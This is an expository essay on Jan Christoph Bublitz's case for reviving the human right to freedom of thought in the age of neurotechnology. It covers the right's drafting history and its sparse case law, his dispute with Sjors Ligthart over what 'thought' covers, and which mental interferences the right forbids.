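# Jan Christoph Bublitz's case for reviving freedom of thought as a fundamental right

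## The neglected right and Bublitz's 2014 plea

Jan Christoph Bublitz is a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg who works on criminal law, human rights, and the overlap between law, philosophy and cognitive science. In 2014 he published "Freedom of Thought in the Age of Neuroscience" in the *Archiv für Rechts- und Sozialphilosophie*, a German journal of legal and social philosophy. He argues that international law already contains a human right to freedom of thought, that this right has hardly been used, and that lawyers should revive it because states and others are gaining tools to read and alter minds.

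Writers were concerned about brain science and liberty before 2014. Since about 2000, Americans such as Richard Glen Boire and Wrye Sententia had argued for "cognitive liberty", a person's freedom to alter their own mind or refuse to have it altered. Bublitz instead turned to freedom of thought, a right that most states had already accepted. In *What is thought, or what should it be?* (2025), the Dutch legal scholar Sjors Ligthart disagrees with him about the scope of the right but counts him among the first to bring the debate into human rights law.

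### The right in international law

The right first appears in Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which begins, "Everyone has the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion". The rest of the article does not mention thought again and lists only freedoms concerning religion or belief: the freedom to change it, and the freedom to manifest it, alone or with others, in "teaching, practice, worship and observance".

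Unlike the Declaration, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, in force since 1976, is a treaty and binds the states that have joined it. Article 18 of the Covenant keeps the opening words of the Declaration's version but replaces the freedom to change a religion or belief with the freedom "to have or to adopt" one. It also adds a paragraph that forbids coercion impairing this freedom. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies, stays close to the Declaration and has no separate clause on coercion.

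The wording varies more in other treaties. The American Convention of 1969 couples thought with expression, the African Charter of 1981 omits thought altogether, and the Arab Charter of 2004 allows the law to restrict it. Bublitz still argues for treating freedom of thought as one right across the treaties in his chapter of *The Law and Ethics of Freedom of Thought, Volume 1* (2021), which he edited with the American law professor Marc Jonathan Blitz. That is easy to accept for the Declaration, the Covenant and the European Convention, but the Arab Charter fits badly.

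Lawyers divide Article 18 into an inner and an outer side. The inner side, or *forum internum*, covers unexpressed thoughts, beliefs and conscience. In religious thought, the Latin term meant the inner court in which a person faces God and confesses sins. The outer side, or *forum externum*, covers acts that manifest a religion or belief, such as worship or a conscientious objector's refusal of military service. This protection is a privilege, since it may excuse the objector from a duty that everyone else must perform. Thought belongs only to the inner side, so a person who voices a thought relies on Article 19, the right to freedom of expression.

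The level of protection differs too. States may limit outward manifestations for reasons such as public safety, health or the rights of others, but they may not limit the inner side at all. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, confirmed this in its General Comment No. 22 of 1993, and Article 4 of the Covenant forbids states to suspend the right even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. For most rights, a court asks whether the state interfered and then whether it had good enough reason. For an absolute right, any interference is a violation, whatever the reason. The traditional defence of such strictness, as Bublitz reports it, is that a person's inner life does not directly touch other people, so the law should not regulate it. Whether such strict protection can be maintained in hard cases is disputed.

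The legal right is much narrower than the political ideal of the same name. When the European Union awards its Sakharov Prize for Freedom of Thought to human rights activists, it honours open debate, a free press and tolerance of dissent. A state can commit itself to these without giving any individual a claim that a court could enforce. It can also uphold the ideal in general and violate the right in a particular case, such as in a psychiatric ward or an interrogation room. People often invoke freedom of thought in disputes over "cancel culture", but Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, assign these disputes to freedom of expression.

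### How "thought" entered Article 18

Early drafts of Article 18 protected only religion and conscience. As Ligthart reads the records, the drafters added thought to cover philosophical, political and scientific views as well. Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher and diplomat, pressed for the addition. Shadi Nasseri describes his reasoning in *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human*, an account of a lecture by Bublitz on the drafting history. Malik argued that people are intellectual and spiritual beings as well as material creatures who need economic and social protection, and that the law should recognise their inner freedom. He warned that the modern state put psychological, economic and social pressure on its citizens, and his colleagues in the late 1940s already knew what mass propaganda could do.

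René Cassin, the French delegate who later won the Nobel Peace Prize and presided over the Strasbourg court, called freedom of thought the "origin of all other rights" during the drafting in 1948. Scholars often quote the remark, which is good evidence that the drafters valued the right highly but doesn't show what they meant it to protect. For *'The Mind and Conscience Are the Person's Most Sacred Possessions'* (2025), Bublitz went through the surviving records and found few pertinent remarks, most from meetings of the UN Commission on Human Rights between 1947 and 1949. According to the lecture that Nasseri describes, the archives suggest that the drafters meant the right to be absolute but never settled what "thought" covers or which influences violate it.

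Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the French rapporteur and one of the drafters of the European Convention, said that the article should protect people against "abominable methods of police enquiry" that rob a suspect of control over his intellectual faculties. Beth Shiner (2022), in *The freedom to think*, cites the passage to show that the right was never only symbolic. The passage also shows that at least one drafter worried about techniques for breaking into a suspect's mind long before brain scanners existed.

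### A right almost without cases

Despite this pedigree, Bublitz found almost no case law on freedom of thought. He writes in the 2021 chapter, referring back to his 2014 article, that it "might well be the only human right without real application". Litigation under Article 18 almost exclusively concerns the outward practice of religion and conscience. The few cases about the inner side mostly concern acts that a state forces people to perform against their conscience, especially military service.

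The main exception is *Kang v. Korea*. South Korea kept Kang in solitary confinement for 13 years on terrorism charges and an allegation, which he denied, that he was a communist. His prison ran an "ideology conversion system" under which inmates could expect better treatment and a better chance of parole if they renounced their beliefs and swore to obey the law. The Human Rights Committee found the system coercive and held that South Korea had violated Article 18. But it relied on that article together with freedom of opinion and the ban on political discrimination, and said little about how the pressure had affected Kang's thinking, so even the leading case does little to define the right.

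In 1991 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the Strasbourg court, admitted a complaint from three applicants who said Turkey had violated their freedom of thought by imprisoning them for belonging to its Communist Party. The parties settled the next year, so there was no ruling on the substance. The court itself has remarked in passing that an intention to vote for a particular party is a thought confined to the forum internum. In the United States, where courts derive a freedom of thought from the First Amendment, Simon McCarthy-Jones (2019) found in *The Autonomous Mind* that litigants invoke it most often in cases about sexual thoughts concerning minors.

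The UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, whose mandate includes Article 18, also did not treat thought as a separate subject in a decade of annual reports. Ahmed Shaheed was the first to do so, in his 2021 *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief*. Denmark replied for eight governments in the *Nordic-Baltic Statement on freedom of religion and belief* (2021), agreeing with him that the scope and content of the right remain underdeveloped and poorly understood. Bublitz had made a similar diagnosis seven years earlier.

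### Why lawyers left it alone

The best-known explanation for this neglect is that thought seemed to need no protection. US Supreme Court Justice Frank Murphy wrote in *Jones v. Opelika* in 1942 that the freedom to think is absolute by nature, since even the most despotic ruler cannot govern the "inward workings of the mind". Blitz and Bublitz trace the idea back through a German folk song about thoughts that no hunter can trap and a Roman maxim against punishing thought. John Locke argued in 1689 that outward force can make a man say he believes something but cannot make him believe it, because belief does not obey commands.

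Locke was right that beliefs cannot be commanded. Most people could not believe that the earth is flat even at gunpoint. But beliefs can be caused in other ways. Isolation, exhaustion, one-sided information and drugs all affect the mind without commanding it, and Blitz and Bublitz point to the Inquisition and to thought-reform camps as attempts that sometimes succeeded. Not everyone in authority shared Murphy's confidence, either. Louis Brandeis, a justice of the same court, had predicted in 1928 that psychology and related sciences might yield "means of exploring unexpressed beliefs, thoughts and emotions". Malik and Teitgen evidently thought minds vulnerable as well. The belief in an untouchable mind may explain why judges and scholars did so little with the right after 1948, but it cannot explain why the drafters included it.

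A second cause of neglect is that freedom of thought shares its article with conscience and religion, and many lawyers have treated all three as a single freedom that is mostly about faith. The drafting history encouraged this reading, since nearly all the discussion concerned religion. The Strasbourg court still treats the three together when it says that Article 9 covers only views with a certain "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Blitz and Bublitz object that the drafters put thought first, ahead of conscience and religion, and that liberal tradition gives it a wider meaning, the right to think as one pleases. Still, the merger is a convincing explanation for the neglect, because believers bring most of the complaints and a court that can decide a case on religion need not address thought.

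Free speech also seemed to make a separate right to freedom of thought unnecessary, because people believed that governments could reach thoughts only once someone had spoken or written them. If that belief is wrong, freedom of expression does little for a person whose unspoken thoughts somebody extracts or changes. It may even protect the person changing them, because persuasion and advertising are themselves forms of expression.

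Bublitz has also suggested that courts avoid the right because it is so strong. On Shiner's summary of his view, judges hesitate to use it for fear of creating precedents they will regret. A court that recognised one kind of mental influence as an interference would have to condemn every instance of it, with no room to weigh reasons. The evidence for this theory can only be indirect, because judges seldom explain why they did not use an argument. The ban on torture also counts against the theory in its simple form, since that ban is absolute too and courts apply it regularly. More plausibly, judges are wary because the right is absolute and what it protects is undefined. Bublitz comes close to this view in the 2021 chapter, where he attributes the courts' hesitation to the right's meaning being too ambiguous or too many-layered.

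### The plea, premise by premise

The argument for reviving the right is that it exists in binding law, that lawyers could neglect it because minds were naturally inaccessible, and that neuroscience is now making them accessible. The right therefore needs content that courts and legislators can use. Blitz and Bublitz make a version of this argument in the preface to their volume, which ends by calling for a "renaissance of this neglected right".

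Bublitz's approach has the great advantage that nobody seriously contests the right's existence. He has to persuade lawyers to interpret words that states have already accepted, whereas a campaigner for a new right must persuade states to adopt it. Those words also provide an absolute protection that governments would be unlikely to grant today.

The claim that no one could reach into another person's mind is false for the reasons just given, and drugs alone would refute it. The legal scholar Bruce Winick wrote in 1989 that intrusive psychiatric treatment had already brought the "inward workings of the mind" within the government's reach. Still, until recently nobody had technical means of reading unexpressed thoughts, and the means of changing them were crude. This correction does not weaken Bublitz's plea, because if prisons and hospitals could alter minds decades ago, a usable right was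 overdue before anyone built a brain scanner. The case for reviving the right therefore does not depend on the latest device.

Neuroscience's ability to read minds differs from its ability to alter them. In early decoding experiments, researchers could tell which of a few known types of object a person was looking at, such as a face or a house. The later advance that matters most for the law was a method for decoding thoughts the system had not been trained on. McCarthy-Jones explains that researchers describe each word by its scores on a limited set of features and learn which activity in a person's brain goes with each feature. When that person thinks of a new word, the system derives a profile of scores from the brain activity and looks for the word whose profile fits. In principle, this method covers a basic vocabulary of 30,000 words.

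The results McCarthy-Jones surveyed in 2019 held only under tightly controlled conditions. In one experiment, people played a shooting game in a scanner. Researchers could predict the players' intended movements but not their intention to fire, because the emotion of firing or being fired at masked the signal.

The field has advanced since then. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and two colleagues published a method for reconstructing the meaning of continuous language from brain recordings made without surgery. By November 2026 there was enough work on reconstructing pictures that people only imagine for a methodological review, *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026). Speech brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into words, raise a separate difficulty because their output depends partly on a language model's predictions of which words are likely to come next. *From Neurons to Conversation*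 (2026), a review of these devices, therefore calls on developers to measure how much of the output comes from those predictions and how much from neural evidence.

That caveat matters a good deal for the law because a fluent sentence on a screen may partly reflect the machine's predictions, and a court or an interrogator could mistake it for the person's own thought. So people need the right even if decoders are weak. Punishing someone for a wrongly inferred thought does at least as much harm as punishing them for a correctly inferred one, and Shaheed warned in his report of punishment for "real or inferred thoughts." But a device's success with a patient who wants to be understood shows little about whether it would work on a suspect who wants to keep a secret.

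The evidence for altering minds is older and less specific. A year before Bublitz's article, Christian Ruff, Giuseppe Ugazio and Ernst Fehr reported in *Science* that brain stimulation from outside the skull had changed how far people complied with a social norm. Implanted stimulators, ultrasound and drugs can affect mood, perception and cognition. In the lecture Nasseri reports on, Bublitz named stimulation and drugs as the second great threat, alongside decoding. But changing someone's mood or readiness to comply is different from making them adopt a chosen belief. In 2022, Ligthart and colleagues, including Bublitz, still described manipulating thoughts through brain stimulation as something neurotechnology "might" achieve in the future.

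In a 2025 interview with the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, Bublitz said that some countries use neurotechnology in criminal interrogations and involuntary treatment, though still on a limited scale, and he complained of sensationalist headlines. As a modest example of what is already feasible, he described a company that records a player's brain activity during a game, inserts test images such as red cars, and learns from the reactions what the player likes, perhaps before the player knows it. The third premise is therefore best read as a claim about where the technology is heading, since he does not claim that it already lays minds open. McCarthy-Jones supports the premise in that form with the precautionary principle, under which plausible but uncertain harm justifies action before it occurs. This seems enough for a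 dispute about how to interpret an existing right, because clarifying the law has few drawbacks and a court may wait years for a suitable case.

The words "freedom of thought" do not settle whether the police may scan a suspect for traces of a memory. In the 2021 chapter, Bublitz looks to a theory of the right to supply the intermediate steps, with help from courts and from legislation for particular fields. He also warns against stretching the right too far. He thinks many worries about online advertising and the misuse of personal data are not serious enough for human rights law, and that ordinary statutes can deal with them better. A critic could say the same of some uses of neurotechnology and leave them to privacy law or medical regulation. Bublitz's answer is that those laws allow a government to weigh the protection of a person's mind against the public interest, whereas Article 18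 does not. To apply that stronger protection, courts need a precise definition of "thought", which the drafters never supplied.

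## Which mental states and processes the right protects

"Thought" may mean the faculty of reason, the activity of thinking, the content of a mental state, or all of a person's experience, including emotions. The definition matters because a government may not interfere with a mental state that counts as thought, however good its reasons. For other mental states, a person usually has to rely on rights that allow exceptions, such as the right to privacy.

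Neuroscientists, psychologists and linguists define thought differently, often even within a single discipline, and for purposes that may have nothing to do with law. Scientists therefore cannot settle for lawyers what counts as thought. Ligthart and colleagues, Bublitz among them, concluded in 2022 that the law should have its own definition, as it does for "intent" and "torture". Scientists would then supply evidence on what a given drug or scanner does to the mind.

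### Thoughts, thinking and beliefs

In *Freedom of Thought as an International Human Right*, Bublitz (2021) writes that nobody else, including the state, has a legal claim over the content of a person's thoughts or the type of thinking the person does. He credits this formula to his 2014 article and a 2015 work, then explains what "thoughts" and "thinking" include.

Bublitz treats thoughts roughly as mental representations. Many can be stated in a sentence, but mental images count too. Thinking ranges from understanding language and following logic to free association and artistic imagination. Bublitz also wants to protect the capacities and brain mechanisms that make thinking possible, so a person could invoke the right against a drug that weakened their attention, even if it left their opinions unchanged.

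Bublitz includes beliefs in the ordinary sense of taking something to be true. Most beliefs are dispositional, meaning that people hold them even when they don't have them in mind. Someone asleep, for example, still believes that Paris is in France. Bublitz includes these beliefs because they make up a person's stock of knowledge. He assigns value judgments and desires to freedom of opinion under Article 19. This distinction matters little under the Covenant because, as Ligthart and colleagues point out, the Human Rights Committee allows no exceptions to freedom of opinion either.

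Bublitz excludes emotions from the right. He accepts that psychologists no longer set emotion against reason, because emotions help people decide rationally. But he thinks that covering them would create a freedom of emotion, a different right from the one in Article 18. Tampering with someone's fear or anger is relevant to the right only when it affects the person's thinking. This exclusion is probably the weakest part of his account. If the right protects whatever makes thinking possible, and emotions contribute to good reasoning, then it indirectly protects much of emotional life.

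The word "freedom" could also narrow the right if it meant that only voluntary thoughts were protected. Much of the stream of consciousness would then be unprotected, since many thoughts arise involuntarily. Bublitz rejects this reading because people need protection most where they lack control. He also considers the freethinkers' ideal, which Bertrand Russell described as thinking free from the force of tradition and the tyranny of one's own passions. Bublitz treats this ideal as central because it helped inspire the right, but he doesn't make it a condition of protection, since that would exclude artistic and associative thought.

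### The thought-belief inconsistency

The main textual support for a wide reading is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993), which guides states in interpreting Article 18 of the Covenant. The Committee wrote that the right "encompasses freedom of thought on all matters". It listed "personal conviction" separately in the same sentence, which suggests that it took thought to be wider than conviction.

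"Belief", by contrast, has a narrow technical meaning in this area of law. The French version of the Declaration uses the word *conviction*, and the European Court of Human Rights requires a belief to reach a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". The court's *Guide on Article 9 of the Convention* (2026) lists pacifism, veganism, opposition to abortion and attachment to secularism among the non-religious convictions that have met this standard.

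Bublitz noticed that these two positions conflict, and he calls this the thought-belief inconsistency. Every belief is also a thought, so the Committee's words cover even a commuter's belief that the bus leaves at nine. The Court's test would exclude that belief because it is not a conviction.

The problem remains even if two bodies have simply read two treaties differently, because commentators also give "belief" a technical meaning under the Covenant, where it must rest on a system of principles or a philosophy of life. The UN Human Rights Committee did ask for "belief" to be "broadly construed", but in that passage it was concerned with discrimination against new religions and unpopular minorities, and it gave no sign that it meant to include everyday beliefs, such as beliefs about when a bus leaves.

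Bublitz considers three solutions. One is to treat belief as a special case with its own stricter rule, so that the right covers all thoughts except beliefs. It would then protect a daydream about the bus but not the belief about its departure, which is odd because beliefs are among people's most important thoughts.

Another option is to narrow the whole right to a freedom of conviction. This is at least consistent, and it is close to what Ligthart defends. Bublitz objects that "thought" would then cover almost nothing that "conscience" does not already cover. Belief also appears in Article 18 as an example, since the right "includes" freedom of religion or belief. And the drafters wanted ordinary people to understand the Declaration, so he thinks "thought" should have its ordinary meaning. This argument is in slight tension with the 2022 proposal that the law should stipulate its own meaning,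 though a stipulated meaning can start from the ordinary one.

Bublitz prefers to read the word widely for the inner side of the right and narrowly for the outer side. The law is strict about beliefs because the privilege of acting on them somewhat burdens other people and so has to stay rare. Merely having a belief excuses nobody from anything, so there is no similar reason to ask how weighty it is. He thinks this reading reconciles the Committee with the Court.

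### A child's name

The European Commission of Human Rights came close to applying this solution in *Salonen v. Finland* (1997). Mauri and Soile Salonen wanted to name their daughter Ainut Vain Marjaana, "The One and Only Marjaana". The Finnish authorities would accept Marjaana but refused the rest as incompatible with national practice. The parents replied that they had chosen the name out of ethical conviction, which deserved the same standing as a religion.

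The Commission held that the family's wish to give the name was a thought within Article 9, "taking into consideration the comprehensiveness of the concept of thought". But it rejected the complaint because giving the name expressed no "coherent view on fundamental problems", and so did not manifest a belief, and because nothing stopped the family from using the name in daily life. The Commission's test for what counts as a thought was therefore easier to meet than its test for manifesting a belief.

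The decision is a weak precedent. The only effect of its remark about thought was to let the Commission consider a further complaint of discrimination, which also failed. Benziger (2024), in *The right to freedom of thought under the European Convention*, found no other case that determines what falls under "thought", and no later decision that supports this one. Bublitz himself seems to have changed his view of it. In 2021 he cited it in favour of a wide reading, but by 2025, as Ligthart reports, he was using it as an example of a reading that goes too far.

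### The moderate view

Bublitz now calls his position the robust-scope view, on which "thought" covers thoughts on all matters as well as the activity of thinking. Ligthart's moderate view is that it mainly covers thoughts that have a major impact on how a person lives. Other scholars have also read the word narrowly. In 1981 K. J. Partsch confined it to political and social thought, and in 1997 Malcolm Evans equated it with conscience. Evans worried that a broad and absolute right could prohibit advertising altogether.

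Ligthart argues first from the drafting history, in which "thought" was added to cover philosophical, political and scientific views. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets lawyers consult the drafting record when a term's ordinary meaning is ambiguous, and Bublitz agrees that the meaning of "thought" is vague. Ligthart finds similar language from the preparation of *General comment No. 22*, when a speaker described the freedom as covering convictions in the "political, economic, social, scientific and intellectual spheres". This somewhat weakens Bublitz's best quotation, since "on all matters" may have meant convictions on any subject.

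Bublitz answers that the argument works only if the drafters meant their examples to be exhaustive, and he finds no evidence that they did. The drafters often spoke of protecting the "inner man", which sounds broader. They also worked under political and time pressure and left much of the detail to later interpreters. In his 2025 reply, Ligthart grants that the examples were probably not exhaustive and says only that they "give some direction". The argument then shows only that the right covers at least political, philosophical and scientific views. Bublitz never denied that, so the drafting record does little to settle their disagreement.

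The second argument, based on the Court's wording, is stronger, as Bublitz himself says. The Court has repeatedly stated, sometimes in its Grand Chamber of seventeen judges, that "the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion denotes only those views" that reach the required level of cogency and meet the other criteria. Ligthart infers that the right will generally not cover a choice of socks or a preference for tea over coffee.

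Bublitz replies that most if not all of these cases concerned outward acts, where a strict test makes sense, and that the test cannot simply be applied to inner thought as well. Ligthart makes a good point in response, which is that thought has no outer side in Article 9, so the Court can only mean inner thought when it uses the word under that article. If the Court had wanted to restrict only outward acts, it would have referred to the freedom to manifest one's religion or beliefs, a phrase it uses regularly.

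Taken literally, the formula used by the European Court of Human Rights therefore covers inner thought, though the Court may never have considered the matter. Ligthart concedes that the judges have hardly explained the test and have never applied it to inner thought. Their wording also varies. The Court's guide applies the condition to "a personal or collective conviction" that is to benefit from the right, which leaves open whether a thought that is not a conviction must meet it. But according to the guide, not all opinions or convictions fall within Article 9. Benziger sides with Bublitz, arguing that opinions, religions and beliefs grow out of thought, so it would be "unthinkable" to make thought meet specific requirements.

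### What the law is and what it should be

Bublitz and Ligthart disagree less than the labels suggest, because part of their dispute is about what the law is and part is about what it should be. The drafting record, the Court's formula, the word "includes" and the Committee's phrase "on all matters" all bear on what the law is. On that question, Ligthart's position is stronger in Strasbourg, at least until a suitable case arrives. Bublitz concedes that the law in practice protects only philosophical beliefs of some importance and others like them. His position is stronger under the Covenant, where no comparable formula limits the Committee's words.

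Bublitz's point about privileges helps to interpret the present law if it is read as a claim about the purpose of the test, and supports changing that law if it is read as a claim about what would be justified. Ligthart accepts it as an argument for change. He allows that there could be good reasons to protect the inner side more broadly, and he adds one of his own, that neurotechnologies may threaten people's control over a wide range of mental states.

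But wide protection has drawbacks for other people too, because an absolute ban on interfering with beliefs, even unexpressed ones that may harm nobody, limits what schools, courts and secure hospitals can do. Ligthart names compulsory education, coercive treatment in forensic psychiatry and the duties of witnesses as areas where an unrestricted right covering all thought would cause obvious trouble. Bublitz agrees that an absolute right must be interpreted narrowly, but he would narrow it according to how serious the interference is.

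The moderate view has its own practical weakness, because it makes protection depend on what a thought is about, and an official often cannot know that beforehand. A scanner that picks up trivial preferences may also pick up political ones in the same session, and someone would have to inspect all the results, including the protected ones, to tell them apart.

### The two views applied

A voting intention is protected on both views. In *Russian Conservative Party of Entrepreneurs v. Russia* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights remarked in passing that such an intention belongs to the forum internum, and Ligthart cites this as a sign that Article 9 covers political thought. The context weakens this evidence. A voter had complained, under the separate right to free elections, that the authorities had kept his preferred party off the ballot. The Court answered that an unexpressed intention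 could not support his claim, because nobody can prove or disprove it until the person votes, and because preferences change. It did not apply Article 9 to the intention.

Bublitz and Ligthart differ most clearly over whether the right protects a thought as minor as choosing which socks to wear. Bublitz treats this choice as a thought like any other, though he accepts that reading or influencing it may be too trivial to violate the right. Ligthart holds that it is generally not a protected thought, although he allows that context could matter. In practice, the two views may often lead to the same result.

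The Salonens' wish is harder to classify. The moderate view would probably exclude it, unless a court accepted that a weighty ethical conviction lay behind the name. The robust-scope view should include it if "all matters" is taken literally, which makes Bublitz's later doubts about the decision puzzling. His 2021 chapter may resolve the puzzle, since it assigns desires to freedom of opinion, and a wish is a kind of desire.

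Neither view protects a mood as such. If someone used brain stimulation to make a prisoner cheerful, Bublitz would have to ask how the cheerfulness affected the prisoner's thinking. Without such an effect, the complaint fits more naturally under the right to mental integrity, which Ligthart and colleagues find in Article 8 of the European Convention and in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

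The moderate view has difficulty with unbidden thoughts. Suppose a devout man has a sudden blasphemous idea that he does not endorse. The idea concerns religion, which matters greatly to him, so Ligthart's emphasis on importance suggests that it should be protected. But it lacks cogency and cohesion, and he would not call it his view, so the Court's formula suggests that it should not. Bublitz's view would protect the idea. That seems right, because punishing a person for an idea that merely occurred to him looks like a clear case of punishing thought crime.

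Memories matter most in practice, because the police want to know what suspects and witnesses remember. A suspect's memory of a particular flat is rarely a matter of conviction, so the moderate view would normally leave it to privacy law, where a court can weigh the suspect's interest against the investigation. On the robust-scope view, the memory is one of the suspect's beliefs and has absolute protection, even when the suspect isn't thinking about it. That would bar the police from scanning for it without consent. It would also seem to bar courts from requiring witnesses to remember events truthfully, as courts do every day. Bublitz admits that this requirement looks like a duty to think. He regards the intrusion as trivial in ordinary cases and the public interest as compelling, and suggests that the duty may be an exception to the absolute protection.

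## Which interferences the right forbids, and whether the ban is absolute

Once a court has decided that a memory or belief counts as thought, it still has to decide which interferences the right forbids. Ligthart and colleagues find at least three: forcing a person to reveal their thoughts, imposing sanctions for them, and impermissibly altering them. The ban on alteration is the hardest to apply, because people alter each other's thoughts whenever they talk.

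Bublitz starts from the principle that nobody has a legal claim over what another person thinks. A state therefore cannot impose a duty to think or not think something. But this alone would not stop an official from drugging someone, because the official could do so without accusing the person of breaking a duty. So in *Freedom of Thought as an International Human Right*, Bublitz adds claims against interference and forced disclosure. People can waive these claims, for example by agreeing to cognitive therapy or taking a job that consists of thinking. If an employee fails to do that thinking, the employer may seek damages but may not tamper with the employee's mind.

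### Forced disclosure

Lawyers widely accept that nobody has to reveal their religion, because people forced to disclose a belief can suffer for holding it or for giving it up. Bublitz extends this protection to all unexpressed thoughts. The police would need a suspect's permission to use brain fingerprinting, which looks for signs of recognition in brain activity. They could still draw conclusions from the suspect's face and behaviour, as people do in everyday life. Bublitz would generally leave written thoughts to privacy and data protection law.

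Software makes this boundary harder to draw. In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) imagines an employer who receives a score marking a job applicant as emotionally unstable, based on either a wearable brain sensor or the applicant's old online posts. The applicant faces the same consequences in both cases, but a rule about neural data covers only the sensor. Such scores can also be poor evidence. In one study Horiuchi cites, the older language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from Facebook posts, and their estimates correlated with the people's own reports at only 0.29 on average.

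Horiuchi would regulate both kinds of score from the same starting point, with stricter duties where the method is invasive or the consequences are serious. Bublitz's distinction gives no clear answer if software infers from the applicant's posts a political conviction that the applicant never wrote down, because the posts are expressed thoughts but the conviction is not.

### Punishment for thoughts

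Bublitz rejects thought crimes because, he argues, punishment presupposes that a person has broken a duty, and nobody has duties about what to think. Gabriel Mendlow (2018) reaches the same conclusion in *Why Is It Wrong to Punish Thought?* by arguing that a state may punish only what it may also stop by direct force. Since a state may not forcibly manipulate minds, it may not punish thoughts.

An American case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a government is punishing a thought. In 2000 the city of Lafayette, Indiana, banned a man the courts called John Doe from all its parks for life. He had a long record of sexual offences, most against children, and was last convicted in 1991. That January he had gone to a park, watched several young teenagers for up to half an hour and thought about sexual contact with them. He then told himself to leave before he did something, left, and contacted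 his psychologist. An anonymous caller reported the visit to a probation officer.

Doe argued that the city's park ban punished him for his thoughts. In *Doe v. City of Lafayette* (2004), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the ban by eight votes to three. The majority agreed that a government may not punish "pure thought", but Doe had gone looking for children and, in their view, had brought himself to the brink of a crime. The dissenters said he had done nothing unlawful in the park and that the city would not have cared about his visit if it had not known his thoughts. They also noted that the city's park bans normally lasted a week or a summer.

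The dissenters were probably right about the city's motive, but that does not settle the case, because the legal meaning of an act often depends on the thoughts behind it. Carrying a ladder towards a house at night, for example, has a different legal meaning if the man carrying it is planning a burglary. Bublitz suggests that intention may separate thought from action. By that test, Doe has a good case if he only fantasised, and a weaker one if he went to the park intending to find a victim.

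The majority also regarded the ban as a civil measure rather than a punishment. Bublitz leaves open whether Article 18 forbids non-punitive sanctions for thoughts, such as the loss of a job. This gap is serious because a government could avoid the prohibition by calling a sanction preventive. The court applied the US First Amendment, not Article 18, but a court applying the Covenant would face the same two questions.

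### The disputed duty to support free thought

Some lawyers add that states have a duty to create conditions in which people can think freely. Bublitz believes states should, and perhaps must, promote knowledge and mental skills. He quotes Loukis Loucaides, a former judge of the Strasbourg court, who wrote that an ill-informed person "cannot think freely". States might have to give prisoners pen and paper, since people cannot work through a long calculation or text in their heads. Bublitz accepts that a claim to such tools cannot be absolute, because it concerns the outside world.

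How far this duty goes depends partly on the treaty, because positive duties have a firm basis under the European Convention but a less certain one under the Covenant. Ligthart and colleagues point out that education, the obvious example, already has its own article in the Universal Declaration. They suggest that the duty might still require states to act against a heavily one-sided media landscape, which algorithms and monopolies could produce.

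### When changing a mind becomes an interference

The Covenant expressly forbids coercion, which the UN Human Rights Committee explains in terms of physical force and criminal penalties. Read strictly, this ban would achieve little, because nobody can change a belief on command. Bublitz therefore treats coercion as one of several forbidden kinds of influence. He finds support in two Greek cases about religious conversion.

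In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that Greece had violated a Jehovah's Witness's freedom of religion by convicting him after he talked his way into a woman's home and read to her from a religious book. The judges said that discussing beliefs was proper, but that brainwashing or putting pressure on people in distress was not. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), the court upheld convictions of military officers who had read the Bible to their subordinates and encouraged them to attend church. Nobody had threatened the subordinates, but a soldier cannot easily walk away from a superior, so a conversation that would be harmless between civilians can be improper between an officer and a subordinate.

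Neuroethicists often debate whether it matters how someone changes another person's mind. According to the parity principle, a version of which the philosopher Neil Levy has defended, the means make no moral difference in themselves. Suppose a restaurant owner can make diners hungrier either by showing them photographs of food or by slipping them ghrelin, a hormone that stimulates appetite. If the hormone seems worse, a defender of parity would attribute this to its side effects or the lack of consent. Acting directly on the brain would not in itself make the hormone worse, since photographs change the brain too.

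Bublitz and the German criminal lawyer Reinhard Merkel rejected this principle in a 2014 article. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, call that article seminal and describe its main proposal, a legal right to mental self-determination. Bublitz and Merkel distinguish direct interventions, such as drugs and brain stimulation, from indirect ones, which reach the mind through the senses. The distinction holds even if every mental process is physical, because a photograph and a hormone take different causal routes, and a person usually has more control over the effects of the photograph. The diner can look away from it or remember that restaurants use such pictures to sell food.

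Bublitz's 2021 chapter adds an argument from the rights of the person doing the influencing. A speaker exercises freedom of expression, and that right would be worthless if speakers were never allowed to affect their listeners. Nobody has a comparable right to inject a stranger or set up a magnetic field around their head. This is the better of the two arguments, because a person's control over an influence does not always depend on its causal route. A subliminal image enters through the eyes but leaves the viewer almost no control. A defender of parity could therefore accept everything Bublitz says about control and conclude that control matters rather than the route.

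The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas has a test that avoids this difficulty. He asks whether an influence works through processes that are insensitive to the reasons for and against the change it produces. He sees non-consensual neurointerventions as the most obvious violations, but the test can also cover influences that pass through the senses.

### Bublitz's test and three applications

Under Bublitz's own test, from the 2021 chapter, an influence must first have a substantial negative effect on thought or thinking, which excludes most everyday stimuli. A court would then ask whether the influence respected the person as a self-controlled thinker who forms beliefs in light of evidence. An influence does not do so if it bypasses the person's control, exploits weaknesses in their reasoning, or changes a belief through psychological needs unrelated to it. Finally, the court would ask whether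 whoever exerted the influence was exercising an important right, above all freedom of expression. If so, it would have to reconcile the two rights by considering factors such as the strength of the effect and whether milder means were available.

The test explains what was wrong in *Kang v. Korea*. A prisoner in solitary confinement badly needs better conditions, but that need is not evidence against communism. The prison exploited the need by offering better conditions in return for a change of belief, whether or not the offer amounted to coercion.

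In his 2025 interview with the UOC, Bublitz listed similar criteria and added two that are not separate criteria in the 2021 test: the aim of the influence and whether people are aware of being influenced. He also proposed banning non-consensual neurointerventions by default.

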